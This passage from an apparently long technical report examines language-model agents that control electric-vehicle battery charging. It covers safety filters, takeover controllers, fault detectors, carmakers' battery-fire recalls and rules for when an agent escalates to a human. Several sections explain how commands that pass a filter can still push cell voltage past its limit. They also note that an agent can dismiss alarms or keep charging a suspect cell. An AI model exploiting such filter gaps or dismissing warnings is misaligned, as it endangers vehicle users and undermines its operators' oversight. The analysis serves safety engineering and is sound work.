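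Many schedulers also rely on data from outside the car. The home agent in *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management* (Jonah, 2026) uses live half-hourly prices, weather forecasts and estimates of solar output. A false price could make such an agent charge at the wrong time, though still within the BMS's limits.

### A language model that sets the current

Chan and colleagues went further in their fast-charging study by letting a language model choose the current. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model with about four billion parameters. Each prompt contained the cell readings, the time, the surrounding temperature, the cell's capacity, up to three previous steps, the target charge and the safety limits.

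The model replies in JSON, a text format that other software can read. The reply specifies an operating mode: charge at constant current, charge at constant voltage, discharge, rest, or end the session. It also includes a C-rate, a duration, lower and upper voltage limits, a state of charge at which to stop, and a short reason.

The agent receives no useful input about the battery's age. The software has a field for state of health, the share of the original capacity that remains, but sets it to 1 when no value is available. At best, the agent can infer age from how the voltage responds. This gap is odd because the paper's main argument against ordinary charging rules is that they don't adapt as a battery ages.

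Training had two stages. In the first, the model learned to imitate a fixed rule on 133,618 simulated examples. The rule takes the first line that applies:

| Condition | Command |
|---|---|
| The target charge has been reached | End the session |
| At least 55 °C or 4.17 V | Rest for 120 seconds |
| At least 42 °C or 4.05 V | Charge at 0.25C for 120 seconds |
| At least 35 percentage points below target and no hotter than 35 °C | Charge at 0.8C for 120 seconds |
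| Anything else | Charge at 0.5C for 120 seconds |

A charger could run these five lines without any language model. The second stage was meant to improve on them. For each of up to 1,024 battery states, the model proposed several commands, a simulator ran each for one step, and the training method reinforced those that scored better than the rest of their group. The score was:

r = 1 + 15Δz − 0.2[T − 25]₊ − 500[ΔQ]₊ − 2N − 0.01(Δt/60)

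Here Δz is the gain in state of charge, as a fraction, T is the temperature in °C after the step, ΔQ is the capacity lost, N is the number of times the safety filter intervened, and Δt is the duration in seconds. Only positive values count in the brackets with a plus sign.

Two minutes of charging at 1.5C raise the charge by five percentage points, which adds 0.75 to the score. Each filter intervention subtracts 2, more than five minutes of charging at that rate would add. Ending a step at 35 °C also subtracts 2. Replies that the software couldn't read or run scored between −12 and −6. The scoring therefore strongly favored valid commands that needed no filter intervention.

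But the formula has no term for the voltage that the cell reaches. N counts corrections by the filter, so a command can pass unchanged and drive the voltage too high, and the formula subtracts nothing for the high voltage.

### The filter and its fallback command

The system handles each reply from the model as follows:

1. The software tries to read the reply. If the JSON is invalid, the model gets a second attempt.
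2. If that also fails, the system substitutes a charge at 0.2C for 60 seconds.
3. The filter cuts any charging rate above 1.5C to 1.5C, and any discharging rate above 2.0C to 2.0C.
4. It restricts the duration and keeps the voltage limits in the command between 2.5 and 4.2 volts.
5. It ends control if the cell has reached 60 °C.
6. The simulator applies the resulting command, and the new readings go into the next prompt.

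Chan and colleagues call the fallback in step 2 conservative, which is true for a healthy cell, because one minute at 0.2C adds only a third of a percentage point of charge. But 0.2C is two and a half times the overnight current at the depot, and if the model kept failing for an hour, repeated fallbacks would add 20 percentage points unless another limit ended the charge. The fallback would also keep charging the battery at 55 °C, when the training rule would rest it. For a car that is plugged in, a better default would be zero current with the cooling still running, because an agent's failure is not a reason to keep charging.

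Each decision took about 4.12 seconds on an Nvidia RTX 4090D graphics processor. That is fast enough for commands that last two minutes, and one processor could serve 29 batteries in turn. Decisions for the depot's forty cars would take 165 seconds, which fits within their five-minute updates. The agent is too slow for faults that require a response in under a second, and two failed attempts would take about eight seconds before the fallback began.

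### Results in eight simulated scenarios

The evaluation used three physics models of a lithium-ion cell (DFN, SPM and SPMe) and two published sets of cell properties, in four combinations. The researchers ran each combination at a fixed temperature and again with a changing one. Each run charged a cell from 20% to 80% and discharged it again, for up to 100 cycles. The table gives the percentage of original capacity left after each controller had charged the same total energy. "Standard" means charging at a constant current of 1C and then at a constant voltage. Ranges cover three preference settings in the agent's prompt.

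| Cell model and properties | Temperature | Standard | Best other controller | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFN, Chen2020 | Fixed | 27.56 | 39.16 | 45.99 |
| DFN, Chen2020 | Changing | 33.66 | 46.01 | 46.55–46.73 |
| SPM, Chen2020 | Fixed | 29.97 | 41.78 | 43.08 |
| SPM, Chen2020 | Changing | 32.24 | 45.61 | 43.87–44.19 |
| SPMe, Chen2020 | Fixed | 27.69 | 38.56 | 46.79–47.54 |
| SPMe, Chen2020 | Changing | 34.37 | 47.08 | 47.90–48.49 |
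| SPM, Mohtat2020 | Fixed | 24.48 | 33.82 | 33.82 |
| SPM, Mohtat2020 | Changing | 24.34 | 33.57 | 33.57 |

The agent beat the standard charge in all eight scenarios. It beat the best of the other controllers in five, tied in two and lost in one.

These numbers are weak evidence about real cars. The comparison takes place when the cells have lost more than half their capacity, whereas the instructions in LiBrain's knowledge base are to retire a battery below 70%. In one scenario the agent's cell fell to 80% after only six cycles, while real ageing tests usually run for hundreds or thousands. Each controller ran only once per scenario, so nobody can tell how much of a small difference is due to chance. The paper's abstract mentions five battery chemistries, but the training data covers only lithium-ion and lead-acid, and the evaluation covers only lithium-ion.

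The strongest alternative to the agent was often a profile with a constant 2C command, which the filter cut to 1.5C. When temperatures varied, the agent's capacity loss per unit of energy ranged from 2.5% higher than this profile's to 1.3% lower. The results were probably close, at least in the DFN scenario, because both charged at nearly the same current. The agent charged at about 7.5 amperes for most of the session, which is 1.5C for the five-ampere-hour cell in that simulation. The person who set the filter's 1.5C limit therefore had more influence over the current than the language model did.

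The preference setting, a number in the prompt for how the agent should balance its goals, gave people less influence than it appeared to. In four of the eight scenarios, all three values produced the same remaining capacity. An operator who changed the setting might believe that charging had become gentler when it had not. Somebody has to test that such a setting alters the current before anyone relies on it.

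### Why the voltage still exceeded its limit

No sampled temperature went above 60 °C, but some of the agent's actions took the voltage past its limit. In some configurations this happened more often than with the standard charging profiles. Chan and colleagues conclude that constraining a requested command doesn't guarantee that the battery stays within its limits throughout the step. They propose stricter voltage screening, as well as monitoring while a command runs.

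A simplified charging step shows how this can happen. The voltage at a cell's terminals is roughly its resting voltage plus the current times its internal resistance:

V = V_rest + I × R

Suppose a five-ampere-hour cell has a resting voltage of 3.98 volts and a resistance of 0.025 ohm, and its resting voltage rises by 0.01 volt for each percentage point of charge. The agent requests 1.5C, or 7.5 amperes, for 120 seconds. The terminal voltage starts at 3.98 + 7.5 × 0.025 = 4.168 volts. Both the current and the voltage are within their limits, so the filter lets the command through.

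Over the next two minutes, the cell gains five percentage points of charge and its resting voltage rises to 4.03 volts. Its terminal voltage passes 4.2 volts after 78 seconds and ends at 4.218 volts. Every number in the command was acceptable on its own, but the command lasted too long for the cell's state.

### Clipping, prediction and takeover

Engineers have three general ways to constrain an agent's commands. The simplest is clipping, which replaces a value outside the permitted range with the nearest permitted one:

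I_safe = min(max(I_agent, I_min), I_max)

Clipping needs no model of the battery, takes almost no time and is easy to test exhaustively. The C-rate caps in the fast-charging study work this way. As the example above shows, the weakness of clipping is that it checks only the command itself, not its consequences.

A predictive filter uses a battery model to calculate what the command would do, and then picks the permitted current closest to the one that the agent requested:

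minimise |I − I_agent|

subject to V̂(t + τ, I) ≤ V_max − m and T̂(t + τ, I) ≤ T_max for every τ from 0 to Δt

V̂ and T̂ are the predicted voltage and temperature, Δt is the length of the step, and m is a margin for prediction errors. A complete version also requires that a safe action still be available at the end of the step. During charging, that action is usually to stop the current. This lowers the terminal voltage at once, but a hot cell may continue to heat itself.

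In the worked example, each ampere raises the voltage by 0.025 volt through resistance and by another 0.0067 volt through the charge it adds over two minutes. With no margin, the condition becomes:

3.98 + 0.0317 × I ≤ 4.2

The highest permitted current is about 6.9 amperes, or 1.38C, which brings the voltage to just under 4.2 volts. Respecting the limit reduces the charge gained only slightly, from five percentage points to 4.6.

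The prediction's accuracy depends on the filter's model of the cell. If ageing has raised the cell's resistance to 0.035 ohm and the filter still uses 0.025, a current of 6.9 amperes puts the voltage at 4.22 volts from the start and 4.27 volts by the end. A larger margin m would help, but it would slow charging for every healthy cell. It is better to compare each prediction with the measured voltage and correct the filter's resistance value when they disagree.

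Shorter steps also reduce overshoot. In five seconds at 7.5 amperes, the example cell's voltage rises by only about two millivolts, so a filter that rechecked every five seconds could not overshoot by much. A language model that needs 4.12 seconds per decision can barely keep up, but the filter doesn't have to run at the agent's speed. It can check the voltage many times a second while the agent plans in steps of minutes.

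The third design is takeover, which control engineers call the Simplex architecture. A complex controller runs the system in normal conditions, and a simple, thoroughly tested one takes over when the state approaches a boundary. On a fast charger, the agent might keep control while the highest cell voltage is below 4.15 volts and the highest temperature is below 50 °C. The simple controller would hold the voltage steady and let the current fall if the voltage passed its boundary, or stop the charge and keep the cooling on if the temperature did.

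The boundary has to leave enough time for the switch to act. In the earlier cooling failure, the pack warmed by about 1.2 °C a minute, so going from 50 to 60 °C would take more than eight minutes. At the runaway rate of 3 °C a second, the same rise would take 3.3 seconds, which is less time than the language model takes to make one decision. A simple controller that checks ten times a second could still cut the current in that time, though by then it might be too late to save the cell.

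Takeover also needs a rule for returning control to the agent. If the agent resumes as soon as the temperature falls to 49.9 °C, it may heat the battery again, and the two controllers could keep alternating. Requiring a person's approval makes sense here, as it does for restarting a suspect battery.

All three designs can include a one-way permission that lets the agent lower a limit but never raise it. If an engineer has fixed the maximum at I_fixed and the agent proposes I_agent, the battery accepts:

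I_limit = min(I_fixed, I_agent)

Only a person could then restore a higher limit, provided the agent has no other access to the battery management system (BMS), such as permission to install updates.

### A filter for driving advice

The driving system of Pareek and colleagues applies a filter to discharging. Before a trip the driver types a sentence such as "running late", and every five seconds a language model combines it with recent battery readings. The model doesn't name a current. It gives two numbers, α for how aggressively the driver wants to use the battery and β for how uncertain that judgement is. A fixed formula turns them into a maximum current:

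I_r = α × I_b × (1 − κβ)

I_b is the normal discharge limit and κ determines how strongly uncertainty reduces it. With a limit of 200 amperes, α = 0.9, β = 0.5 and κ = 0.4, the result is 144 amperes. The filter then multiplies this by a factor that is 1 when the battery's voltage is well above its minimum and approaches 0 as the voltage nears that minimum. A factor of 0.5 would leave 72 amperes. The software uses the resulting current to calculate a speed, which it recommends to the driver.

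This design gives the language model fewer opportunities for error than the fast-charging agent's design does. Two bounded numbers are easier to check than a command with several fields, and the factor reduces the current gradually before the voltage reaches its limit. The filter does not predict future voltage, but the voltage has little time to drift during a five-second step.

In a simulated 30-minute drive, the language model lowered α and raised β as the voltage fell. Pareek and colleagues then scaled the battery model's values to as little as half the correct ones and gave the language model contradictory requests, such as to arrive quickly and save the battery. The recommended speeds stayed close to the original ones. These tests measured errors in speed, so they don't show how close the battery came to its minimum voltage when the model was wrong, which is what matters for a safety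 filter.

The paper also includes a proof that such errors have only a bounded effect, but the proof doesn't establish that the filter is safe. Its equations use the unfiltered current I_r, so they leave out the filter. Its long-run bound also requires 3‖A‖² < 1, where A is the matrix that maps the cell's lithium concentrations from one time step to the next. ‖A‖ would have to be below about 0.58, so the concentrations would shrink by more than 40% at every step. A battery at rest keeps its charge, so ‖A‖ is realistically close to 1 and the bound fails.

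A simpler limitation is that the system only recommends a speed, which the driver can ignore. The filter makes that advice safer but doesn't physically limit the battery. If a driver in a hurry presses the accelerator harder, the battery's actual current will differ from the filtered current, and the car depends on its BMS as before.

### What a filter lets through

Every filter depends on its measurements. If a voltage sensor reads 30 millivolts low, a cell at 4.22 volts appears to be at 4.19 and passes. The agent usually receives the same false reading, so it won't detect the error either. A second sensor helps only if it can fail independently of the first. Averages cause a similar problem. In a pack with 96 cells in series, one cell that is 100 millivolts too high raises the average by about one millivolt, so the filter has to check the highest cell. The fast-charging study avoided this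 problem because it simulated single cells.

A filter enforces a wrong limit as strictly as a correct one. Lithium iron phosphate cells normally stop charging at about 3.65 volts, so a 4.2-volt limit copied from another chemistry would allow serious overcharging. The fast-charging study contains a mild version of this mistake. Its training rule becomes more conservative at 4.05 volts, but the training data includes lead-acid cells that operate at about 2.05 to 2.23 volts, so the voltage thresholds could never take effect for those cells.

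A more practical gap is that the filter Chan and colleagues describe has an upper temperature limit but no lower one. The training rule assigns its highest current, 0.8C, to any cell at or below 35 °C that is far from its target. Taken literally, the rule would allow that current at −10 °C, although charging below freezing can deposit metallic lithium. The simulations could not reveal the omission because every test began at 25 °C. Someone who knows batteries has to check the list for missing limits, because a test of the existing ones would pass.

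Some harm builds up from commands that are each acceptable. An agent that always charges at exactly 1.5C never exceeds the current limit, but it may wear out a fleet's batteries years early. A filter that checks one step at a time cannot detect this. Engineers can add limits over longer periods, such as a maximum number of fast charges a month, and record how often the filter corrects the agent.

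Stopping can also do harm. The fast-charging filter ends control at 60 °C, which is reasonable for a simulated cell, but a real car may still need power for cooling or propulsion. Engineers therefore have to specify what replaces a rejected command when the car is parked, charging or moving. If one faulty update wrongly halted charging for all forty cars at the depot for an hour, the fleet would miss about 193 kilowatt-hours of charging, enough to fill more than three packs. Staff who had to deal with that every week would be tempted to loosen the limits.

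Car 17 would pass every check in the fast-charging study. It is charging at 0.08C against a limit of 1.5C, its voltages are within range, and a sensor that reads three degrees above its neighbours is still far below 60 °C. A predictive filter would also allow the next five minutes of charging, because its model describes a healthy cell. The warning sign is the difference between one cell and the others, which a filter that compares each value with a fixed limit doesn't detect.

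## Battery fault detectors and the faults they miss

A detector is a sensor or program that turns readings into an alarm. If no detector raises an alarm when a cell in a car's battery differs from the others, a person will probably get involved only at a scheduled inspection or when someone smells smoke.

### What each signal can show

Voltage spread is the cheapest signal, because the BMS already measures the cell voltages. The detector compares each cell with the middle value for the pack and looks for one that drifts away. A small internal short circuit discharges its cell with a leakage current of

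I = V / R

Suppose the depot's 60-kilowatt-hour pack has 96 cells in series, each with a capacity of 169 ampere-hours at 3.7 volts. A 100-ohm short circuit in one cell would leak 37 milliamperes and lower that cell's charge by about half a percentage point a day. If each percentage point lost lowers the voltage by 10 millivolts, a detector with a 30-millivolt threshold would take almost six days to raise an alarm. With a 1-ohm short circuit, it would take about 80 minutes.

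Balancing can hide such a leak. The BMS drains the fuller cells to match the weak one, so the spread between cells shrinks while the fault remains. A good detector therefore also tracks how much balancing each cell needs. Lithium iron phosphate cells are harder to monitor because their voltage barely changes over most of the charge range. A damaged separator that still keeps the electrodes apart causes no leak, so the cell's voltage looks normal.

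Temperature reveals only the larger leaks. The 100-ohm short circuit produces 0.14 watts of heat, too little to notice. The 1-ohm short circuit produces about 14 watts, which would warm a 3.6-kilogram cell by 0.2 °C a minute if no heat escaped. A pack has fewer temperature sensors than cells, so the warm cell may sit between two sensors. In car 17, the temperature and voltage signals support each other, because a faulty temperature sensor would not make a cell's voltage lag.

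Decomposing electrolyte gives off gases such as carbon dioxide, hydrogen and carbon monoxide. Ullah and colleagues cite experiments in which gas gave earlier warning than voltage or temperature. But a sealed cell can hold its gas until the casing leaks or a vent opens, and a sensor outside the cell detects nothing before then. Gas sensors also add cost and need calibration.

Pressure rises inside a failing cell while it is still sealed, and a sensor can detect this as swelling or as force against the neighboring cells. A single pressure sensor in the pack's housing is simpler, but it mainly detects the burst of gas when a cell vents. By then the alarm is more useful for getting people away than for saving the cell.

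Impedance is a cell's opposition to alternating current. To measure it, a circuit sends a small alternating current through the cell at several frequencies and records the voltage response, which changes with internal temperature and damage. *Physics-Enhanced Deep Learning for Proactive Thermal Runaway Forecasting in Li-Ion Batteries* (Khan, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) lists the weaknesses of published impedance methods, including noise in ageing cells, sensor drift and poor reliability during fast charging. An operator would most want a dependable warning in those conditions.

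Thermal images can reveal surface hot spots that a handful of sensors would miss, but the camera needs a clear view of the cells, which a closed pack blocks. A camera in the depot could detect a very hot car, but not a three-degree difference inside car 17's battery.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate and lead time

Lead time describes how early a detector's warnings come. Two other numbers describe how reliable they are:

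- Detection rate = dangerous faults that triggered a valid warning / all dangerous faults
- False alarm rate = healthy cases that triggered an alarm / all healthy cases

A more sensitive threshold usually improves the lead time and the detection rate but also raises the false alarm rate. None of these numbers means much alone, because a detector that always raises an alarm detects every fault, and one that catches only the slowest faults can have a long average lead time.

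Researchers also count false alarms differently. Ullah and colleagues define the false alarm rate as the share of all tests with at least one false warning, and they count a warning as false if it came too early in a test that did end in thermal runaway. They propose that a warning system should give more than 10 seconds of lead time, detect more than 85% of runaways and raise false alarms in fewer than 10% of tests. Ten seconds can be enough for software to cut the current or turn up the cooling, but not for the depot supervisor to respond.

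### Crush tests on single cells

The same researchers tested their own system against these minimums. They crushed 30 commercial cells at three states of charge and recorded temperature, voltage, force and deformation twice a second. Twenty of the cells went into thermal runaway. They checked the system's warnings on each test after training it on the other 29.

The system passed, with an average lead time of 15.6 seconds, a detection rate of 92% and a false alarm rate of 2.7%. The best of the simpler models had a lead time of 9.2 seconds and a detection rate of 78%. The false alarm figure needs caution. It can't be the share of the 30 tests that had a false alarm, because one such test would make it 3.3%. Even 30 tests without a false alarm would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 10%, which is the proposed limit.

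The larger problem is that the system relies on a force sensor. Without it, the lead time fell to 6.2 seconds and the detection rate to 65%, both below the system's own minimums. Force is an unusually good signal when a machine is crushing the cell, but Ullah and colleagues acknowledge that voltage, impedance, gas or the rate of heating may be more informative for overcharging, external heating or ageing. An ordinary BMS doesn't measure the force on each cell, so the results without the sensor are probably closer to what a car could achieve.

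*Infrared Hotspot-Guided Early Warning of Lithium-Ion Battery Thermal Runaway Under Mechanical Abuse* (Ullah, Khan and Zamir, 2026) describes a larger experiment that compared thermal images with ordinary readings. In each of its 199 tests, a machine pressed an indenter into a cylindrical cell. An infrared camera recorded ten frames a second, so the published lead times can be converted into seconds. The last column of the table counts every test without a warning as zero.

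| Warning signal | Tests with a warning | Average lead time when it worked | Average over all 199 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage below 3.5 V | 74 (37%) | 2.1 s | 0.8 s |
| Surface temperature above 50 °C | 76 (38%) | 2.1 s | 0.8 s |
| Hot spot more than 1.5 times its starting area | 44 (22%) | 2.2 s | 0.5 s |
| Rising temperature differences across the surface | 143 (72%) | 4.0 s | 2.9 s |

The infrared signal did best, but it gave no warning in 56 tests. Five of the 199 recordings contain nothing from before runaway, so no signal could have given a warning in those. According to the paper's abstract, the infrared warning came 40 frames before the voltage warning. In the detailed results, however, it came 40 frames before runaway itself and, on average, about 19 frames (1.9 seconds) before the voltage warning. The comparison doesn't include a false alarm rate for these four thresholds.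 In a car, uneven cooling or sunlight on one side of the pack might cause temperature differences without any fault.

Voltage can be a very misleading sign of a cell's condition. In one test, a cell's voltage stayed at 4.0 volts while its surface heated from 31 to 230 °C, and collapsed only after the surface had passed 256 °C. The researchers labelled the heating period "stable". The same three researchers wrote the 30-test study, and under its 150 °C definition this cell would already have been in thermal runaway by the end of that period. Lead times from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when the papers come from the same laboratory.

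The researchers also trained a model to combine the camera with the other readings and predict runaway within the next two seconds. Its average lead time was about 1.5 seconds. It scored 0.908 on a common measure of how well a model separates dangerous moments from safe ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model without the camera scored 0.896, so thermal images added little once the force and deformation were known.

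Khan and colleagues instead forecast the cell's temperature. Their model's average error was only 0.07 °C, but it predicted just one time step beyond a window of 50. An accurate forecast of the next reading is not an early warning, and they report neither a lead time nor a false alarm rate. Even a better model would have had hardly any time to warn in their nail tests, because thermal runaway began almost immediately after the nail pierced the cell.

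### From a crushed cell to an ageing pack

Crush tests are most relevant to collisions. Car 17 is parked, and nothing has pressed on its battery. If it has an internal short circuit, the cause may be a manufacturing defect or years of wear, and the fault may have been growing for weeks. The larger crush study trained its model on data from before runaway, averaging 6.4 seconds per test, which includes no example of a cell deteriorating over a week.

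The rest of the pack makes detection harder too. Many packs connect several cells in parallel, so healthy cells hold up a faulty cell's voltage while feeding current into it. Cooling removes some of the heat that would reveal a fault. Ageing changes each cell's resistance and capacity at a slightly different rate, so differences between cells that would suggest a fault in a new pack may be normal after eight years. A detector has to find faults despite these effects while the car accelerates, brakes and charges.

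A false alarm rate per crush test can't be converted into false alarms per car per year, because the tests include no ordinary driving, cold mornings or fast charging. Estimating that number requires long records from healthy cars.

Some of these objections don't apply to the fleet data behind BatteryAgent and LiBrain, because it comes from batteries in use. But BatteryAgent labelled charges only as normal or abnormal, so its results don't show how long before a fire the warning would have come. Recalls provide the best public evidence of what happens when carmakers rely on detectors in customers' cars.

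### Jeep: three recalls for battery fires

The recall filings concern diagnostic software in cars, not AI agents. But an agent that relies on the same readings could miss the same faults, even if its reasoning is sound.

Jeep's plug-in hybrids went through three recalls. In November 2023 the manufacturer, FCA US, recalled 32,125 Wranglers after battery fires, according to *High Voltage Battery Module/Pack* (2025), a filing by Samsung SDI, which supplied the cells. Dealers installed new monitoring software, but by July 2024 three of the updated vehicles had caught fire.

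The second recall covered 154,032 Wranglers and Grand Cherokees. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V720* (2025), FCA US called the first software "ineffective at detecting certain abnormalities" in the battery. The likely cause was separator damage combined with "other complex interactions" inside the cell. Dealers installed revised software and replaced the battery if needed.

The revised software failed in the same way. By October 2025, FCA US had reports of nine fires in vehicles with the second update and ten more in vehicles whose cells were not covered by that recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V741* (2025) expanded the recall to 320,068 vehicles. The new remedy is another software update, a replacement battery if needed, and an unlimited warranty extension for owners whose cars display a message about the defect.

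In nine of the fires, the vehicle had been updated and the new detector missed the fault. The other ten vehicles did not have the detector because the manufacturer had drawn the recall too narrowly. Between the two filings, FCA US raised its estimate of how many recalled vehicles had the defect from 1% to 5%, which suggests that no one knew much about where the faulty cells were.

Both filings list the warning an owner might receive as "None". Ford used similar Samsung cells in a different battery design and reported that an internal short circuit would trigger a "Stop Safely Now" message, according to Samsung SDI. The filing gives no lead time for this message, so it is unclear whether the message would come early enough to prevent a fire.

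### Jaguar: software, then a buyback

Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) also began with diagnostic software for its electric I-PACE. JLR's dealer bulletin *Battery Energy Control Module (BECM)* (2025) gives an installation time of no more than 15 minutes. The software can then take up to 30 days to assess the battery, and owners should keep the car away from buildings during that time. If the software identifies a risk, it warns the driver and limits charging to 75%. A dealer then inspects the battery and replaces the affected module if necessary.

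Some dealers used the wrong equipment or carried out the update incorrectly, so the battery controller never received the new software. The software supplier also found an error in the version for 2019 and 2020 cars that left out part of the required detection. In both cases, cars lacked the protection their owners expected, even though the repair could look complete from the outside.

Three updated 2019 cars caught fire in the United States, one in January 2024 and two on consecutive days that July. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V633* (2025), JLR concluded that the software did not adequately protect updated 2019 cars. The company recalled 2,760 of them, limited their charge to 80% and then decided to buy them back. JLR said part of the safety risk was that owners of updated cars wrongly believed the software protected them.

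According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V927* (2025), even the charge limit did not reach every car, because some dealers had not started that update or had not completed it correctly. In its dealer presentation *Safety Recall H514*, JLR told dealers to stop diagnosing and repairing 2019 batteries that the software had flagged, and to send the owners to the buyback instead.

In February 2026 JLR recalled another 2,278 cars from the 2020 and 2021 model years. It had no reports of US fires in these cars with the protective software installed, but reports from other countries showed that a risk remained. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V067* (2026) lists a 90% charge limit as the interim remedy while JLR develops a permanent one. The investigation had found folded metal tabs inside some cells, which can contribute to short circuits, but had not identified the other conditions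 that probably also have to be present.

### Chevrolet Bolt: new modules, then software again

General Motors started with a stronger remedy for the Chevrolet Bolt. Its first recall covered 50,932 cars, according to *2017–2019 Chevrolet Bolt EV Recall*, vindecoder.site's copy of the NHTSA record. Dealers tested the batteries, replaced suspect modules and installed software to monitor the batteries for later changes. The final remedy became available in late April 2021.

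That July, GM learned of two alleged fires in cars that had received it. Inspectors found that the battery was the likely source of one fire. They could not examine the other car, so the cause of that fire remains unknown, according to GM's *N212343880 Chronology of Defect / Noncompliance Determination* (2021). GM decided on a second recall the day after the inspection. Four days later, engineers from GM and the supplier LG identified the cause as two rare manufacturing defects in the same cell. GM widened the recall after another fire and further inspections showed that cars outside it could have the same defects.

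The remedy in the second recall was to replace the defective modules. NHTSA's *Electric Vehicle Battery Fires* (2022), the summary that closed the agency's investigation, counts 24 reported fires. Some of them happened before the software update, so the count doesn't measure how often the detector failed.

GM later returned to monitoring for the 2020–2022 cars. GM's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Safety Recall N212345944* describes software that limits charging to 80% for about 6,200 miles. If the software finds a problem, it alerts the driver, and a dealer replaces the module. If it finds nothing, it raises the limit to 100% without a dealer visit.

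Because of this last step, a missed fault leaves the owner without a warning and also removes the charge limit that was reducing the risk. For a driverless fleet, an engineer could review the data before the limit rises. The review would help only if the engineer could examine evidence beyond the detector's "no fault" result, such as the raw cell voltages or the amount of balancing.

Installation went wrong here too. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24V-481* says GM found that its service system could let a technician claim payment for the update when the installation was incomplete or incorrect. Justia's *CHEVROLET BOLT EV 2021* (2024) puts the resulting recall at 72 cars. A later NHTSA notice added 107 cars in which the installation may have failed. The numbers are small, but an operator who relies on a detector should confirm that each car is running it, because a dealer's payment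 record is not enough to show this.

### The case for monitoring software

Carmakers have good reasons to try software first. FCA US estimates that 95% of the vehicles in the third Jeep recall don't have the defect, so replacing every battery would mean removing about 304,000 sound ones along with 16,000 faulty ones. Replacement batteries also take time to build, and software can reach cars much sooner.

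Monitoring has also found real problems. JLR reports that its software detected faults that could have led to overheating, and that the software then limited the affected batteries. Its supplier has been inspecting modules that the software flagged for signs of folded tabs. According to NHTSA, information from the first Bolt update helped GM and LG identify the two defects, so the software was useful for the investigation even though it had not prevented every fire. InsideEVs' *Some 2020-22 Chevy Bolt Owners May Not Get Replacement Batteries* relays a second-hand account that most batteries GM removed from newer Bolts were not defective. If so, replacing all of them would have been largely wasteful.

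The charge limits reduce the energy in every recalled battery, including those whose faults the detector misses. A manufacturer can also set them before anyone understands the cause. FCA US went further and advised owners not to recharge until the repair, because a depleted battery carries less risk. A depot could similarly hold a suspect group of cars at a lower charge while engineers investigate, though this would shorten their range.

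### Missing numbers in the recall record

The recalls show that these detectors missed some dangerous faults, but the detection rate can't be calculated from them because the filings record only the fires that happened, not the ones the software prevented. For example, the filings would show three fires if the I-PACE software had flagged 97 of 100 batteries that would otherwise have burned, a detection rate of 97%. They would also show three fires if there had been only three such batteries and the software had flagged none of them.

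Even a full list of flagged batteries would not show which ones would have caught fire, because nobody can observe that once a dealer has replaced the module. Inspectors can open the module and look for the defect, but most defective cells may never burn, especially if a fire also requires other conditions that the investigators have not identified.

The number of cars with working software is also uncertain, because the filings give the number of recalled vehicles but not how many were running the software when the fires occurred, or for how long. Nine fires among 154,032 Jeeps would be one in about 17,000, but if only half the vehicles had received the update, it would be one in about 8,600. Recalls also overrepresent failures, since a manufacturer whose first update works has no reason to file a second recall.

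Manufacturers could fill most of these gaps by publishing, for each software version, how many cars ran it and for how long, how many batteries it flagged, what inspectors found inside them, and which fires came without a warning.

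## Rules for when an agent must ask a human

Noticing the odd cell in car 17 helps only if someone who can act hears about it. If the rule for when the agent must ask a human is too narrow, the agent keeps charging a failing cell. If the rule is too broad, the supervisor spends the night answering questions about healthy cars and may have little attention left for the faulty one.

In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) has the agent escalate to a human if any one of three conditions is met: its estimated chance of success falls below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the action would cost more than the agent may spend on its own. Roitman also lists tasks outside the agent's defined scope and cases where a safety rule has been triggered.

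### Six triggers and their blind spots

For a battery, the triggers can be more specific:

| Trigger | Example at the depot | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | The hottest cell reaches 50 °C | Faults whose readings stay within the limits, as in car 17 |
| Model uncertainty | The agent puts the chance that a cell is healthy below 99% | Confident mistakes |
| Irreversible action | The agent wants to restart a suspect battery | Harm from carrying on as before |
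| Condition outside the tested range | A car arrives at −10 °C and every test began at 25 °C | Untested combinations of ordinary conditions |
| Disagreement between detectors | The voltage check reports a fault and the temperature check doesn't | Errors that both detectors share |
| Repeated filter interventions | The safety filter changes three commands in a row | An agent whose commands need correcting only every second time |

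The software should enforce physical limits without asking a human first. At 50 °C, it should cut the current and then tell the supervisor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, likewise leaves fast hazards to automatic local protection.

The list of irreversible actions has to include continuing after a warning and dismissing a warning. *The Law of Stop* (2026) proposes limiting what an agent can make irreversible before a stop takes effect, except where delay would itself be dangerous. Roitman's examples are sending emails, deleting files and making purchases, which are all distinct commands. With a battery, the irreversible step may be continuing what the agent is already doing. An agent that keeps charging car 17, or dismisses an alarm, as LiBrain can, issues no new command, so a list of distinct commands would not cover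 it.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes robots that request a correction when they are uncertain, meaning their model spreads its probability over many possible next outputs. It also describes robots that hand over control in novel states, for which they have no example to imitate. A battery operator can start with a simpler method, a written list of the temperatures, ages, chemistries and charging rates that the tests covered. Software can check a car against that list without any learned model.

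The closest published example of counting interventions is for robot arms. In *AutoIntervene*, Tang and Zhi (2026) compare each short sequence of proposed movements with successful demonstrations. Each rejected proposal adds one to a counter, and an accepted proposal resets it to zero. When the counter reaches a set number, an operator takes control. The robot gets control back only after a run of acceptable proposals, which prevents rapid switching. With two-minute charging commands, three rejections in a row would take about six minutes. If every second command needed correction, the counter would never reach three, so a battery operator should also count the corrections over an hour.

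### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the agent has chosen an action, and there is a chance p that it is wrong. If a wrong action causes a loss L, acting without asking has an expected cost of pL. Asking changes the cost in four ways:

- The review itself costs c.
- Waiting for the answer causes harm D.
- The reviewer corrects a wrong action in time with probability q, so an expected loss of p(1 − q)L remains.
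- The reviewer wrongly blocks a good action with probability r, at a cost B, which adds (1 − p)rB.

Asking is cheaper when

pL > c + D + p(1 − q)L + (1 − p)rB

Subtracting p(1 − q)L from both sides gives the rule:

p·q·L > c + D + (1 − p)·r·B

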